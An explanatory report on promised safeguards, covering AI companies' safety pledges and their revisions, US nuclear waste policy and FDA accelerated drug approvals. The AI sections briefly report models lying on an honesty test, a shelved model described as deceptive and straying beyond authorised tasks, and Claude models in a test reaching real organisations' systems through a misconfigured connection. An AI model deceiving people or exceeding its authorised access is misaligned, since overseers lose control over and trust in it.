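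OpenAI promised 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by 2023, so the promised amount would shrink as a share of a growing total. If the total doubled every year, the promised amount would be 10 per cent of it after one year and 1.25 per cent after four. Such growth would not explain a share of 1 or 2 per cent for a team that lasted less than a year. OpenAI might have meant to provide most of the computing power later, but it dissolved the team that was supposed to use it. A target for the first year would have exposed the shortfall sooner.

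The only decision that seems to have depended on this pledge is OpenAI's own choice to keep building more capable models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the New Yorker that the company would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects".

### A tool for copyright owners

In May 2024, OpenAI announced Media Manager, a tool that would let artists and publishers tell the company which works they owned and whether it could use them to train AI. The tool was due by 2025, according to *OpenAI is touting a new plan to protect creator works* (Goldman, 2024).

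EU copyright law lets companies copy works for data mining unless the owners opt out in an appropriate way, such as a machine-readable notice. Wolters Kluwer's *Open AI's vison for a social contract* presents OpenAI's Media Manager as a response to the practical limits of that opt-out. The tool therefore served to justify OpenAI's own decision to keep training on work whose owners had not given permission. Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner for creators, predicted that most creators would never hear of the tool but that it would be "used to defend the mass exploitation of creative work".

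In August 2024 a spokesperson said that OpenAI's Media Manager was still in development. By January 2025 OpenAI had missed its deadline and stopped mentioning the tool, according to PetaPixel's *OpenAI Fails to Deliver Opt-Out System for Photographers* (2025). *OpenAI Failed to Deliver Opt-out Tool* (2025) quotes a former employee who told TechCrunch, "I don't remember anyone working on it." If that memory is accurate, the tool failed for lack of effort rather than because of the difficulty of recognising copyrighted text, images, audio and video from many sources, which might have excused a delay.

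### Late frameworks and late reports

Elon Musk's xAI published a draft of its safety framework in February 2025, but much of it was placeholders. According to Gallagher, a fuller version followed in August, six months after the company's self-imposed deadline.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without the safety report it had promised for such models. On 2 April a spokesperson told Fortune that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming", but it had still not appeared a week later. Google also did not answer when Fortune asked whether British or American government evaluators had examined the model, although it had promised at the Seoul AI summit to explain how, if at all, outsiders were involved in its risk assessments.

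Google said in its defence that it had done the testing and was only late in publishing the report. The part of the White House pledge that Nolan and Kahn quote sets no deadline for a report, so Google could argue that it had not broken the pledge. But a report is most useful before release, when a customer or government can still decide whether to rely on the model. OpenAI had made the same mistake earlier that year, publishing its report on the Deep Research model weeks after launch.

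### Thresholds that companies judge for themselves

xAI's August framework included an unusually clear promise not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. One week later the company released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9 per cent of the time. Outsiders could tell that this exceeded the limit only because xAI had published a number. xAI said the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher replied that dishonesty is arguably more dangerous in models that carry out tasks by themselves. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, lied 49 per cent of the time, just inside the limit.

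Vaguer conditions are easier to dispute. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated "High" for cybersecurity. According to Gallagher, that rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. OpenAI said the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were meant only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to measure. The outside analysts Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler concluded that the wording was clear, but no independent body existed to settle the question before release.

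Google faced a similar dispute that month over an update to Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model. Google had promised in its framework to run new evaluations after any material increase in performance. The update scored 84.6 per cent on a test of abstract reasoning, against 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google first said that its evaluations of the older model still applied, then added that it had run further tests.

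### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy required the company to stop scaling up its models if it failed to build the necessary safeguards.

Anthropic's policy set out AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Each level matched a set of abilities with the safeguards they required. Level 2 covered the models of the time. Level 3 covered any model that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that passed half of a set of tasks testing for early signs that it could replicate itself. Anthropic (2023) promised to pause making its models more capable, or to delay releasing them, whenever their abilities were growing faster than it could meet the matching safety requirements.

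Anthropic's policy came close to an engineering commitment. It had a specification, tests and a severe consequence for failure, though Anthropic ran the tests, could revise the policy and left the higher levels largely undefined. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a submission to the British government, described the promised pause as perhaps the policy's "most notable aspect". The government was already urging companies to adopt such policies. Anthropic was acting as an advocate when it cited its promise to a government that was deciding how to handle the technology, but this does not show that Britain held back a law because of the promise.

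Anthropic delivered the safeguards for level 3 and activated them for relevant models in May 2025. They include software that checks users' requests and the model's answers and blocks material that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic says it applied safeguards as a precaution when it could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Also in May 2025, it narrowed the level's security standard to no longer require protection against theft by sophisticated insiders. It said the threats in question did not depend much on such theft.

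Anthropic no longer commits to the pause in its original form. The third version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), published on 24 February 2026, separates what the company will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. A new roadmap sets goals that are "nonbinding but publicly-declared". Anthropic now commits to delays only in certain situations, which the policy lists in an appendix. These situations involve "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff or double the pace of AI progress.

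| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead | Delay until it has a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| All competitors with such models have strong safeguards | Match or exceed them, and delay until it can |
| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
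| A close competitor has weak safeguards | No commitment to delay, though it "would strongly consider" a pause |

The original promise would have mattered most in the last situation, because commercial pressure to continue is strongest when a careless rival is close.

### Anthropic's reasons for the change

Anthropic argues that the risk to society depends on what every developer does. It says that if it stopped development while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told TIME that the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

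The company adds that governments acted more slowly than it had hoped and that some higher-level safeguards may be impossible for one company to build. It cites a RAND report's judgment that protection against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible". The company's tests were also less decisive than expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high.

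The argument about competitors is a serious one, but Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too. A footnote to the original policy rejected measuring a model's added risk against other companies' models, because the danger of those models would not make it acceptable for Anthropic's to be dangerous. The promise was valuable to outsiders in large part because it was worded unconditionally.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave a different reason. He said the prospect of a ruinous pause created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous abilities, although he did not believe Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements as a result. Any promise has this weakness when its maker also runs the test, because a harsher penalty gives the maker more reason to find that it has passed. But Anthropic could have addressed this by letting an outsider decide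 whether a model had reached the danger threshold.

Many outsiders regarded the revision as a broken commitment, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Anthropic had always reserved the right to change the policy, and it announced the change before reaching the levels where it expected trouble. But anyone who had relied on the promise lost the protection it was supposed to provide.

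### The review of July 2026

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Anthropic was not alone. Staff at the institute, an American nonprofit, gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, using 37 indicators in six areas. They drew on company documents, test results, news reports and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades.

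Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each and Meta with a D+. The American company xAI, China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral failed. The institute reported that all four leading companies had weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model approached a danger threshold. All four had also abandoned earlier bans on military use.

The grades are informed opinions. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) pointed out that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic AI risk and that several panel members share its concerns. Mistral objected that the method penalises companies whose customers can download and modify their models. The institute acknowledged that it could not verify what companies told it and that a poor grade may partly reflect a company's secrecy.

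The finding about pauses is firmer because it concerns published policies. In December 2025, METR still listed all four companies' frameworks as containing conditions for halting development. Sabina Nong, who led the institute's evidence-gathering, said that OpenAI had put conditions on pausing similar to Anthropic's, while Google DeepMind and Meta had "voided those commitments entirely", according to *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026). She also said that Anthropic would now consider pausing only if its competitors did the same. That is slightly overstated, because Anthropic still promises a delay when it has a clear lead and says it may pause in other cases.

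Shortly before the review, Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support a pause. Their proposals required companies in several countries, including the United States and China, to stop together under terms that everyone could verify. None defined what would trigger a pause or who would decide. It would be hard for a company to break such a promise, because the conditions that would require it to pause may never arise.

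### A release that OpenAI held back

Two months after the review, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October 2026. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks people had authorised.

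OpenAI gave up a planned product in a crowded market without a regulator ordering it to, which is good evidence that a company can hold back when doing so is costly. The decision also counts against the view that competitive pressure always overrides restraint. It is less clear how far the example extends to an open-ended pause, since OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026). And because OpenAI set the standard and judged the result, outsiders could not tell whether it would have applied the same standard to a more valuable model.

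Outside evaluators could help check whether companies are keeping their commitments. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to give them "employee-like access" for this purpose. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that OpenAI backed the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress that would require companies to accept such evaluators. Anthropic had already promised in its revised policy to commission a review of its compliance about once a year, though that review would cover procedure and not whether the safeguards worked.

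Evaluators who are given only access to a model can report a broken promise but cannot stop a release. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, told Rubio-Licht that evaluations also need agreed measurements, a duty to fix the problems evaluators find, and clear responsibility for fixing them.

### State laws that make frameworks binding

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to write, publish, implement and comply with a safety framework, so a company that ignores its framework can break the law. If the law had applied in August 2025, and xAI had included its limit on lying by its models in the required framework, the state could have challenged the release of Grok Code Fast 1.

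New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). An Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect at the same time. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

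A law that enforces a company's own promises also gives the company a reason to promise less. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, but shortly before the law took effect, it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. According to Gallagher, this framework defines levels of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. The more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy remained voluntary, which let Anthropic drop the unconditional pause from it in February 2026. Anthropic says it wants the policy to focus on its most important measures against catastrophe and will meet other legal duties in separate documents. This is a sensible way to organise the documents, but it means the law does not enforce the stronger promises.

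The fines are also small. California can impose at most $1 million per violation, and New York's limit for a first violation is the same. Gallagher cites reports that Anthropic's revenue was approaching $20 billion a year. At that rate, it would take in $1 million in about 26 minutes. A public finding that a company had broken the law might hurt it more than the fine, especially with customers who need reliable suppliers.

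Audits would address a different problem, which is that no one independent checks what a company did. They would help most in disputes like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, where the company and its critics read the same framework differently, and much less when a framework demands so little that the company would pass anyway. Policy analyst Dean Ball defends the freedom that SB 53 leaves to companies, arguing that the technology changes too fast for legislators to set the best standards. He may be right about technical details, but a legislature could still require companies to give notice and reasons before weakening a commitment.

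### When a safety claim deceives customers

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, can act against AI companies without a statute about AI. On 30 September 2026, the day after the White House accord, it confirmed an investigation, opened that summer, into OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over risks to consumers. As of early October, it had accused nobody of breaking the law and had not said whether it was preparing a deception case, according to Brinsa, a consultant.

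Deception law applies to a claim or omission that is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something important. Companies also need a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it. The FTC can also act against an unfair practice if it shows that the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh.

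In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that three Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations during a set of evaluations. A prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the test machines were misconfigured and had a connection, which the models used. Anthropic said that its standard safeguards, which it had reduced or removed for the test, would have prevented this. The prompt was not an advertisement, so it did not deceive any customer. But Brinsa notes that if a sales document told a business that its AI agents ran in a contained environment, that might count as a claim that the FTC could test against the company's logs.

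Laws against deceptive marketing are easier to apply to statements about what a product does now, such as Tesla's marketing of "Full Self-Driving", which California's regulator found deceptive. A promise to pause in future is harder to prosecute, because the FTC would probably have to show that the company never meant to keep it or hid a later decision not to. A company that publicly withdraws its promise, as Anthropic did, gives the FTC much less to prosecute than one that breaks it in secret.

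## Nuclear plants licensed in expectation of a waste repository

In August 1984 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American power reactors, announced that it had "reasonable assurance" that a permanent underground store for nuclear waste would be available by 2007 to 2009. No American repository for this waste has opened, but the NRC relied on that finding to keep licensing plants that had no permanent disposal site. It recorded its reliance in writing and kept revising the record for 30 years, whereas in most cases outsiders have to work out how far a regulator relied on a promised safeguard.

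### What a repository is for

Fuel rods work efficiently in a reactor for four to six years. When operators take them out, the rods are hot and give off enough radiation to kill someone nearby within minutes, according to *State of New York v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2012), a ruling by the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit. The rods go into a deep pool of water, which cools them and blocks the radiation. Operators can later move them into dry casks, large containers of concrete and steel.

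Some of the radioactive material lasts far longer than any pool or cask. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so about 6 per cent of it remains after 100,000 years. Pools and casks need people to guard, inspect and eventually replace them, and no human institution has lasted nearly that long.

A geological repository is meant to work without anyone looking after it. Under Finland's design, staff will seal the fuel in iron-and-copper canisters and place them in tunnels 400 to 450 metres down in the bedrock, as Xinhua's *Finnish regulator backs operating license for world's 1st spent nuclear fuel repository* (2026) describes. The canisters keep groundwater away from the fuel, and the rock slows anything that leaks.

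### Two pools that were filling up

The companies that built most of America's early plants expected to keep spent fuel in pools only until it was cool enough to transport. It would then go to permanent disposal or to a reprocessing plant, which would extract the usable uranium and plutonium. But no repository existed, and in 1977 President Carter suspended commercial reprocessing because of fears about the spread of plutonium.

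As the plants' spent-fuel pools filled, some reactors faced closure. Vermont Yankee's pool had room for 600 fuel assemblies, or bundles of rods, and the plant would have had to close in August 1978. The two reactors at Prairie Island in Minnesota shared a pool for 198 assemblies and would have had to close by the spring of 1979. Both plants asked the NRC to let them pack the fuel more tightly, which would raise the limits to 2,000 assemblies at Vermont Yankee and 687 at Prairie Island. Objectors argued that the NRC first had to consider what would happen if the fuel was never removed.

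An NRC appeal board dismissed the objection by citing a 1977 statement by the commission. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, had asked the NRC to stop licensing reactors until it could find that disposal would be safe. The NRC refused, saying it had "reasonable confidence" that safe disposal would come "in due course". The commission had held no hearing on the evidence, as one of its members pointed out, but the board treated the statement as a policy that licensing decisions should assume there would be a repository.

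In May 1979, in *State of Minnesota v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, the D.C. Circuit sent the matter back to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). It told the NRC to determine whether there was reasonable assurance of an off-site solution for the spent fuel by 2007 to 2009, when the plants' licences would expire, and if not, whether the fuel could safely stay at the plants after that. The judges left the permits to pack the fuel more tightly in force, because cancelling them would have shut the plants. The environmental group then asked for a halt to licensing, but the NRC replied that the court had not intended one.

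### A date that kept moving

In its *Waste Confidence Rulemaking* (1984), the NRC answered the court by finding that a repository would be available by 2007 to 2009, the years the court had asked about. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2008) later recounted that those years came from the expiry of the two plants' licences. They were not based on a construction schedule, though they did leave about ten years' slack after 1998, the deadline Congress had by then set for the government to start collecting fuel.

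| Year | When the NRC expected a repository | How long it thought plants could store fuel safely |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | When needed | No formal finding |
| 1984 | By 2007 to 2009 | At least 30 years after a plant's licensed life |
| 1990 | By 2025 | At least 30 years |
| 2010 | "When necessary" | At least 60 years |

The 2010 wording, "when necessary", was close to that of 1977. It appeared in the same year that the Obama administration moved to abandon Yucca Mountain in Nevada, the only site the government was pursuing. Because the new wording gave no date, it could not be proved wrong by a missed one, as the 1984 and 1990 forecasts have been.

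In its defence, the NRC told the court that no law required it to name a date and that overcoming political obstacles was not its responsibility. It also cited the Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982, which obliges the government to pursue a repository, as evidence of commitment. The NRC was therefore basing part of its confidence on Congress, but the judges had observed in 1979 that Congress allowed licensing to continue because it relied on the NRC's assurances.

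The promised safeguard is more closely linked to the decisions it was used to justify here than in any of the earlier cases. In 2012 the court found that the NRC used its findings "to allow the licensing of nuclear plants". Because the findings applied to every application, someone opposing a particular reactor could not dispute them.

### The question the NRC had not asked

Four states, a Native American community living beside the Prairie Island plant and several environmental groups challenged the 2010 findings. They won in June 2012 on a narrow point. Federal law requires agencies to examine the environmental effects of major decisions, and the court held that this means considering both how likely a harm is and how bad it would be:

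expected harm = probability × consequences

An agency may skip examining the consequences of a possible outcome only if its probability is practically zero. "Reasonable assurance" of a repository left a much higher chance than that of never having one, yet the NRC had never examined what would happen if nobody built it. The judges wrote that the NRC apparently had "no long-term plan other than hoping for a geologic repository". In its standard table of the environmental effects of nuclear fuel, the NRC had assumed that a repository existed.

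The court found similar gaps in the NRC's case for 60 years of storage. Some pools had leaked and contaminated groundwater, and the NRC reasoned that because those leaks had done negligible harm to health in the near term, future leaks would also do negligible harm. The court said the earlier leaks might have been harmless because of local conditions or luck. The NRC had also estimated the probability of fires, which could start if a pool lost its water, but not the damage they would do.

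The judges said they shared the challengers' "considerable skepticism" that politics would allow a repository, but they did not rule on whether it would. The NRC did not have to prove that a repository would be built, but it did have to study what would happen if none were.

For two years from that August, the NRC issued no final licences that depended on the findings, although existing plants kept running and its staff kept reviewing applications. The Heritage Foundation's *Obama Administration*, a critique from a conservative research group, blamed the NRC for tying licences to the findings. It argued that the 1982 Act had resolved the waste issue, so the findings were obsolete and only let opponents block reactors by blocking Yucca Mountain. This argument treats a legal duty to build a repository as equivalent to having one, and the government had already been in breach of that duty for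 more than a decade.

### Storage with no end date

In 2014 the NRC adopted a new rule and resumed licensing. This time it analysed storage for 60 years after a reactor's licensed life, for another century after that, and indefinitely. Several states and environmental groups sued again, and the D.C. Circuit (2016) upheld the rule.

The new analysis covers the outcome the earlier findings left out, but it depends on another promise. According to a case summary by Midpage, the NRC assumed that operators would empty the pools within 60 years, that someone would replace the dry casks every 100 years, and that institutions would control the sites permanently. Over 100,000 years, that means about a thousand replacements. The court accepted these as reasonable predictions, and they may well be for the first century or two. After that, the NRC is relying on permanent human care, which a repository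 would make unnecessary.

### A contract with a deadline and damages

In contracts signed under the Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982, the Department of Energy also promised reactor operators that it would begin collecting their spent fuel by 31 January 1998. In return, the operators would pay a tenth of a cent for every kilowatt-hour of nuclear electricity. The Center on Global Energy Policy's *How an Amended DOE Contract for Nuclear Waste Will Affect New Reactors* notes that the department has still not taken possession of any spent fuel under these contracts.

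On paper, this was one of the best-designed commitments of any case so far. It had a deadline and a dedicated source of money, and the companies could sue for the cost of storing fuel the government should have removed. They sued, and by 2009 the government had paid $565 million. The department expected the total to exceed $12 billion even if it began collecting fuel by 2020, according to congressional testimony by Cawley (2009). The government has now paid $12.2 billion without collecting any fuel, and estimates that it could owe up to $44 billion more, according to a House committee memo reproduced in Hill Heat's *Nuclear Spent Fuel Policy* (2026).

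In fiscal year 2025 the payments came to $1.1 billion, or about $3 million a day. They have not worked as a penalty because they come from a permanent Treasury account for claims against the government, so the department does not lose the money from its budget and Congress does not have to vote for it. The fees that customers paid remain in a fund of $51 billion. The government no longer had a plan for spending the money, so a court stopped it from collecting more, and the department suspended the fee in 2014.

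The Department of Energy has rewritten its contract for newer reactors. *Amended DOE standard contract reduces SNF responsibility, report says* (Nuclear News, 2026) reports that Matt Bowen and Rama Ponangi of Columbia University concluded that the changes may reduce federal liabilities but give "little to no assurance" that the government will ever take the fuel. Anthropic did something similar when it replaced its unconditional pause with a narrower commitment, although, unlike the department, it had never been ordered by a court to pay damages.

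### California's opposite rule

California declined to rely on the forecast, and in 1976 it passed a law barring the state from approving a new nuclear plant until its energy commission finds that a demonstrated technology for disposing of high-level waste exists and that the federal government has approved it. The law does not require a repository to be open. Power companies challenged the law, arguing that only the federal government may regulate nuclear safety. In 1983 the US Supreme Court upheld it in *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission*, accepting that the state's concern was economic, because a plant with nowhere to send its waste might have to close early or cost its customers more than they expected.

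The law exempted reactors already under construction, and four of them opened in the 1980s. Nobody has started building a power reactor in California since. The law is not the only reason, because for about 30 years hardly any American company wanted to build one anywhere.

When a repository is delayed, California's rule makes whoever wants a new plant wait, while the NRC's approach lets the plant run and leaves the waste with the communities around it. California's rule may have deprived the state of some low-carbon electricity. Whether avoiding more waste justifies that loss depends largely on how dangerous it is to leave the fuel at the plants.

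### Whether storage at the plants has been good enough

The industry and the NRC argue that storing the fuel this way has been safe. The House memo describes more than 99,000 tons of fuel as "stored safely" at 75 sites in 33 states. The NRC told the court in 2012 that past leaks had done minimal harm, that it had a list of 26 measures to reduce the risk further, and that even in the worst case a pool fire was extremely unlikely.

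This is a strong defence of the interim safeguard, and it suggests that closing Vermont Yankee and Prairie Island in the late 1970s would have sacrificed a great deal of electricity for little gain in safety. The interim safeguard in Tempe was a driver who was watching her phone, whereas pools and casks have largely kept the waste safe for decades. But the companies and the NRC promised that storage would be temporary, and about a quarter of the sites no longer have a working reactor. A few decades of safe storage are also weak evidence that it will remain safe for the next few centuries.

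### Finland's repository

On 22 October 2026 Finland's government licensed the world's first permanent repository for spent fuel, 22 years after construction began on the site, according to eNCA's *Finland grants licence for world's first nuclear waste repository* (2026). It may hold 6,500 tonnes in about 3,300 canisters. The repository is not yet operating. World Nuclear News' *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository* (2026) reports that the regulator still has to inspect it and that Posiva, the company that built it, has given no starting date.

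Finland also ran reactors for decades before it had anywhere to put their waste, and its repository was late too. Posiva had applied for a licence that would start in March 2024, but the regulator's safety review, due by the end of 2023, took until August 2026. Still, Finland has shown that engineers can build a repository and satisfy an independent regulator, which makes it hard to blame the American failure on the technology. Scale is a better excuse, since Posiva plans to bury at most 60 canisters a year, or roughly 120 tonnes of fuel, while American reactors add about 2,000 tons. The United States would need about 17 repositories working at that rate just to keep up with new waste.

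### American policy in 2026

Congress designated Yucca Mountain as the site for a US waste repository in 2002, and the Department of Energy applied for a licence in 2008. The Obama administration tried to withdraw the application, but a court ordered the NRC to continue reviewing it, and in 2015 the NRC found that the repository could reasonably be expected to protect public health for a million years. About 300 legal objections remain unresolved, and Congress has not provided the money to resolve them. Yucca Mountain is still the only site the law allows the government to consider for permanent disposal, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

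The Trump administration wants to put nuclear waste in states that volunteer to take it, according to *Leaked document reveals White House nuclear waste plan* (Northey and Camacho, 2026). In January 2026 the Department of Energy invited states to host "Nuclear Lifecycle Innovation Campuses", which could combine fuel production, reprocessing and waste disposal. By July it had five contenders, all of which had agreed to accept waste from around the country in return for federal help with nuclear energy and jobs, according to *Utah is a finalist for Energy Department nuclear campus, including waste storage* (KUER, 2026).

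On 1 December the department announced that Utah, Tennessee and Oklahoma were moving ahead. KSL's *Utah moves 1 step closer to hosting nuclear energy campus* reports that the states still have to negotiate agreements, and that the environmental group HEAL Utah objects to Utah becoming "the nation's dumping ground". In its original invitation the department expected the first facilities to open around 2027, but the December announcement gave no timetable.

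## Drug trials and automatic brakes, where delivery can be counted

The *Exxon Valdez* spill, the Uber crash in Tempe and the arrest of Robert Williams are well known because something went wrong. Safeguards that arrive on time seldom lead to inquiries or lawsuits, so these cases cannot show how often promised safeguards fail. Suppose companies make 1,000 promises and break 50. If the public hears about 40 of the broken promises and 10 of the kept ones, 80% of the promises it hears about will have been broken, compared with 5% of all promises.

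To find how often promises are kept, someone has to list every promise of one kind, including those that weren't kept. This is possible for two American programmes. Drug companies promise further trials in return for early approval, and 20 carmakers promised to fit automatic brakes by 2022.

### A drug now and a trial later

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally approves a drug after trials that measure whether it helps patients, for example by extending their lives. Since 1992 it has also offered accelerated approval for serious diseases, which lets a company rely on a surrogate endpoint, an early sign such as a shrinking tumour that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit. In return, the company has to run a confirmatory trial to find out whether the drug does help patients, usually while it is on sale. If the trial fails, the FDA can withdraw its approval.

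The promised safeguard is the trial, and the decision it is used to justify is the drug's approval. The law makes the approval conditional on the trial. Until the trial's results are available, patients depend on the early evidence, which generally comes from smaller or shorter studies that can miss rare or delayed side effects.

In 2022 the inspector general of the US health department checked how many of these trials companies had finished. The FDA's main drug centre had granted 278 accelerated approvals by the end of 2021. Companies had completed the trials for 139 of them, taking 48 months on average, and 35 approvals had ended in withdrawal, according to RAPS's *OIG raises concerns about accelerated approval*. The other 104 still had unfinished trials. According to HHS OIG's *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, 35 of these had at least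 one trial past its original completion date. Four were between five and nearly 12 years late.

About a third of the unfinished cases were therefore overdue, or 13 per cent of all approvals. Neither figure measures the share of companies that missed their deadline, because a trial that finished three years late counts as completed. A quarter of the approvals also dated from 2020 and 2021, so many of their trials had had little time to become overdue.

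### What counts as keeping the promise

A company that promises to run a trial cannot promise that the drug will pass it. If the trial shows no benefit and the drug comes off the market, the safeguard has worked, although some patients took an ineffective drug in the meantime.

In December 2014, the FDA granted accelerated approval to olaparib, an ovarian cancer drug, for patients with an inherited BRCA mutation, because tumours had shrunk in a study of 137 people with no comparison group. A later trial randomly assigned 266 patients to olaparib or chemotherapy and found that olaparib had a negative effect on survival, according to *Assessment of Objective Response Rate by Investigator vs. Blinded Independent Central Review*. Its maker then withdrew it for this use, after years on sale. In *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, Tibau, Hwang and colleagues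 (2025) calculated that the median time on the market was 3.8 years among all the cancer approvals that ended in withdrawal.

The best recent evidence on how many drugs pass comes from a study by Ian Liu and colleagues of the 46 cancer drugs that won accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017. Each drug had more than five years for its trial, but only 20 (43 per cent) had shown a clinical benefit, according to AACR's *Fewer Than Half of Accelerated Approval Drugs Showed Clinical Benefit* (2024). Ten had left the market, and seven were still awaiting an outcome after a median of 6.3 years. The FDA had given regular approval to the other 29, so at least nine drugs obtained it without showing such a benefit.

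Those nine are more troubling than the ten withdrawals. The FDA often accepts a second surrogate, such as the time before a cancer starts growing again, as confirmation, and it once converted an approval even though the confirmatory trial was negative. Edward Cliff, the study's senior author, said the agency gives up "significant leverage" when it converts an approval, because it is then harder to withdraw the drug or get further trials finished on time.

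Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025), in *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, applied a stricter test, whether patients survived longer, to a larger sample of 90 approved uses from 2012 to 2020. The results depend heavily on which question is asked.

| Question | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals to 2021 with an overdue trial | 35 of 278 | 13% |
| Approvals to 2021 with an unfinished trial | 104 of 278 | 37% |
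| Cancer drugs approved in 2013–17 that showed a clinical benefit | 20 of 46 | 43% |
| Cancer uses approved in 2012–20 with evidence of longer survival | 27 of 90 | 30% |

Trials found no survival benefit for 30 of the 90 uses, and nobody yet knew whether there was one for another 33, so the 30 per cent does not mean that all the other drugs failed.

A pathway with a low success rate can still bring a large benefit. Naci and colleagues estimated that early access gave patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, about 76,000 extra years of life by 2022. Three of the 90 approvals, for melanoma and lung cancer, accounted for 68 per cent of the gain. Early access also cost Medicare an extra $20.1 billion, more than half of it for uses that did not extend life.

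Defenders point out that most unfinished trials are recent. *30+ Years of Accelerated Approval*, an analysis by Friends of Cancer Research, an advocacy group that supports the pathway, counted 344 approvals to December 2024, of which 110 were still unresolved. The FDA had granted 87 of those within the previous five years. The other 23, about 7 per cent of all approvals, had waited longer. *Real-World Clinical Oncology Outcomes Associated with the Accelerated Approval Pathway* (To, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a study led from the drug company Genentech, found that most of the drugs it examined did better in ordinary use than existing treatments. However, patients who receive a new drug may differ from those who don't, which is why regulators usually want a randomised trial.

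### Starting the trial before the sale

Once a drug is on sale, patients have less reason to join a trial in which they might not receive it. In December 2022 Congress therefore allowed the FDA to require a confirmatory trial to be under way before granting accelerated approval.

The FDA's *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway* (2025) explains how the agency would use this power. The FDA would generally treat a trial as under way if it had a suitable completion date, patients had begun to enrol, and the company's progress made timely completion likely. It might make exceptions for some rare diseases, or for a trial that has to wait for an outbreak. Companies must also report progress about every 180 days, and the FDA can use a faster procedure to withdraw a drug if its maker does not pursue the trial diligently. The FDA still listed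 the guidance as a draft in May 2026.

BioSpace's *When Are Confirmatory Trials ‘Underway’?* reports that the FDA rejected Regeneron's cancer drug odronextamab in March 2024, citing the state of enrolment in the confirmatory trials. A Regeneron executive complained that nobody had defined "well underway". The complaint was fair, because the FDA's guidance was still ten months away. But a company has a strong incentive to recruit patients quickly while it still needs the FDA's approval.

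Earlier approvals suggest that the rule should help. Tibau and colleagues examined 102 cancer approvals that the FDA had converted from accelerated to regular approval. The median wait was 2.8 years if the confirmatory trial was running at the time of accelerated approval, and 5.6 years if it was not. The early start may not explain the whole gap, because drugs with larger benefits also reached regular approval sooner, and companies may start trials early for their most promising products. The trial was already running in 81 of the 102 cases even without the new law, so the requirement would have changed only about a fifth of them.

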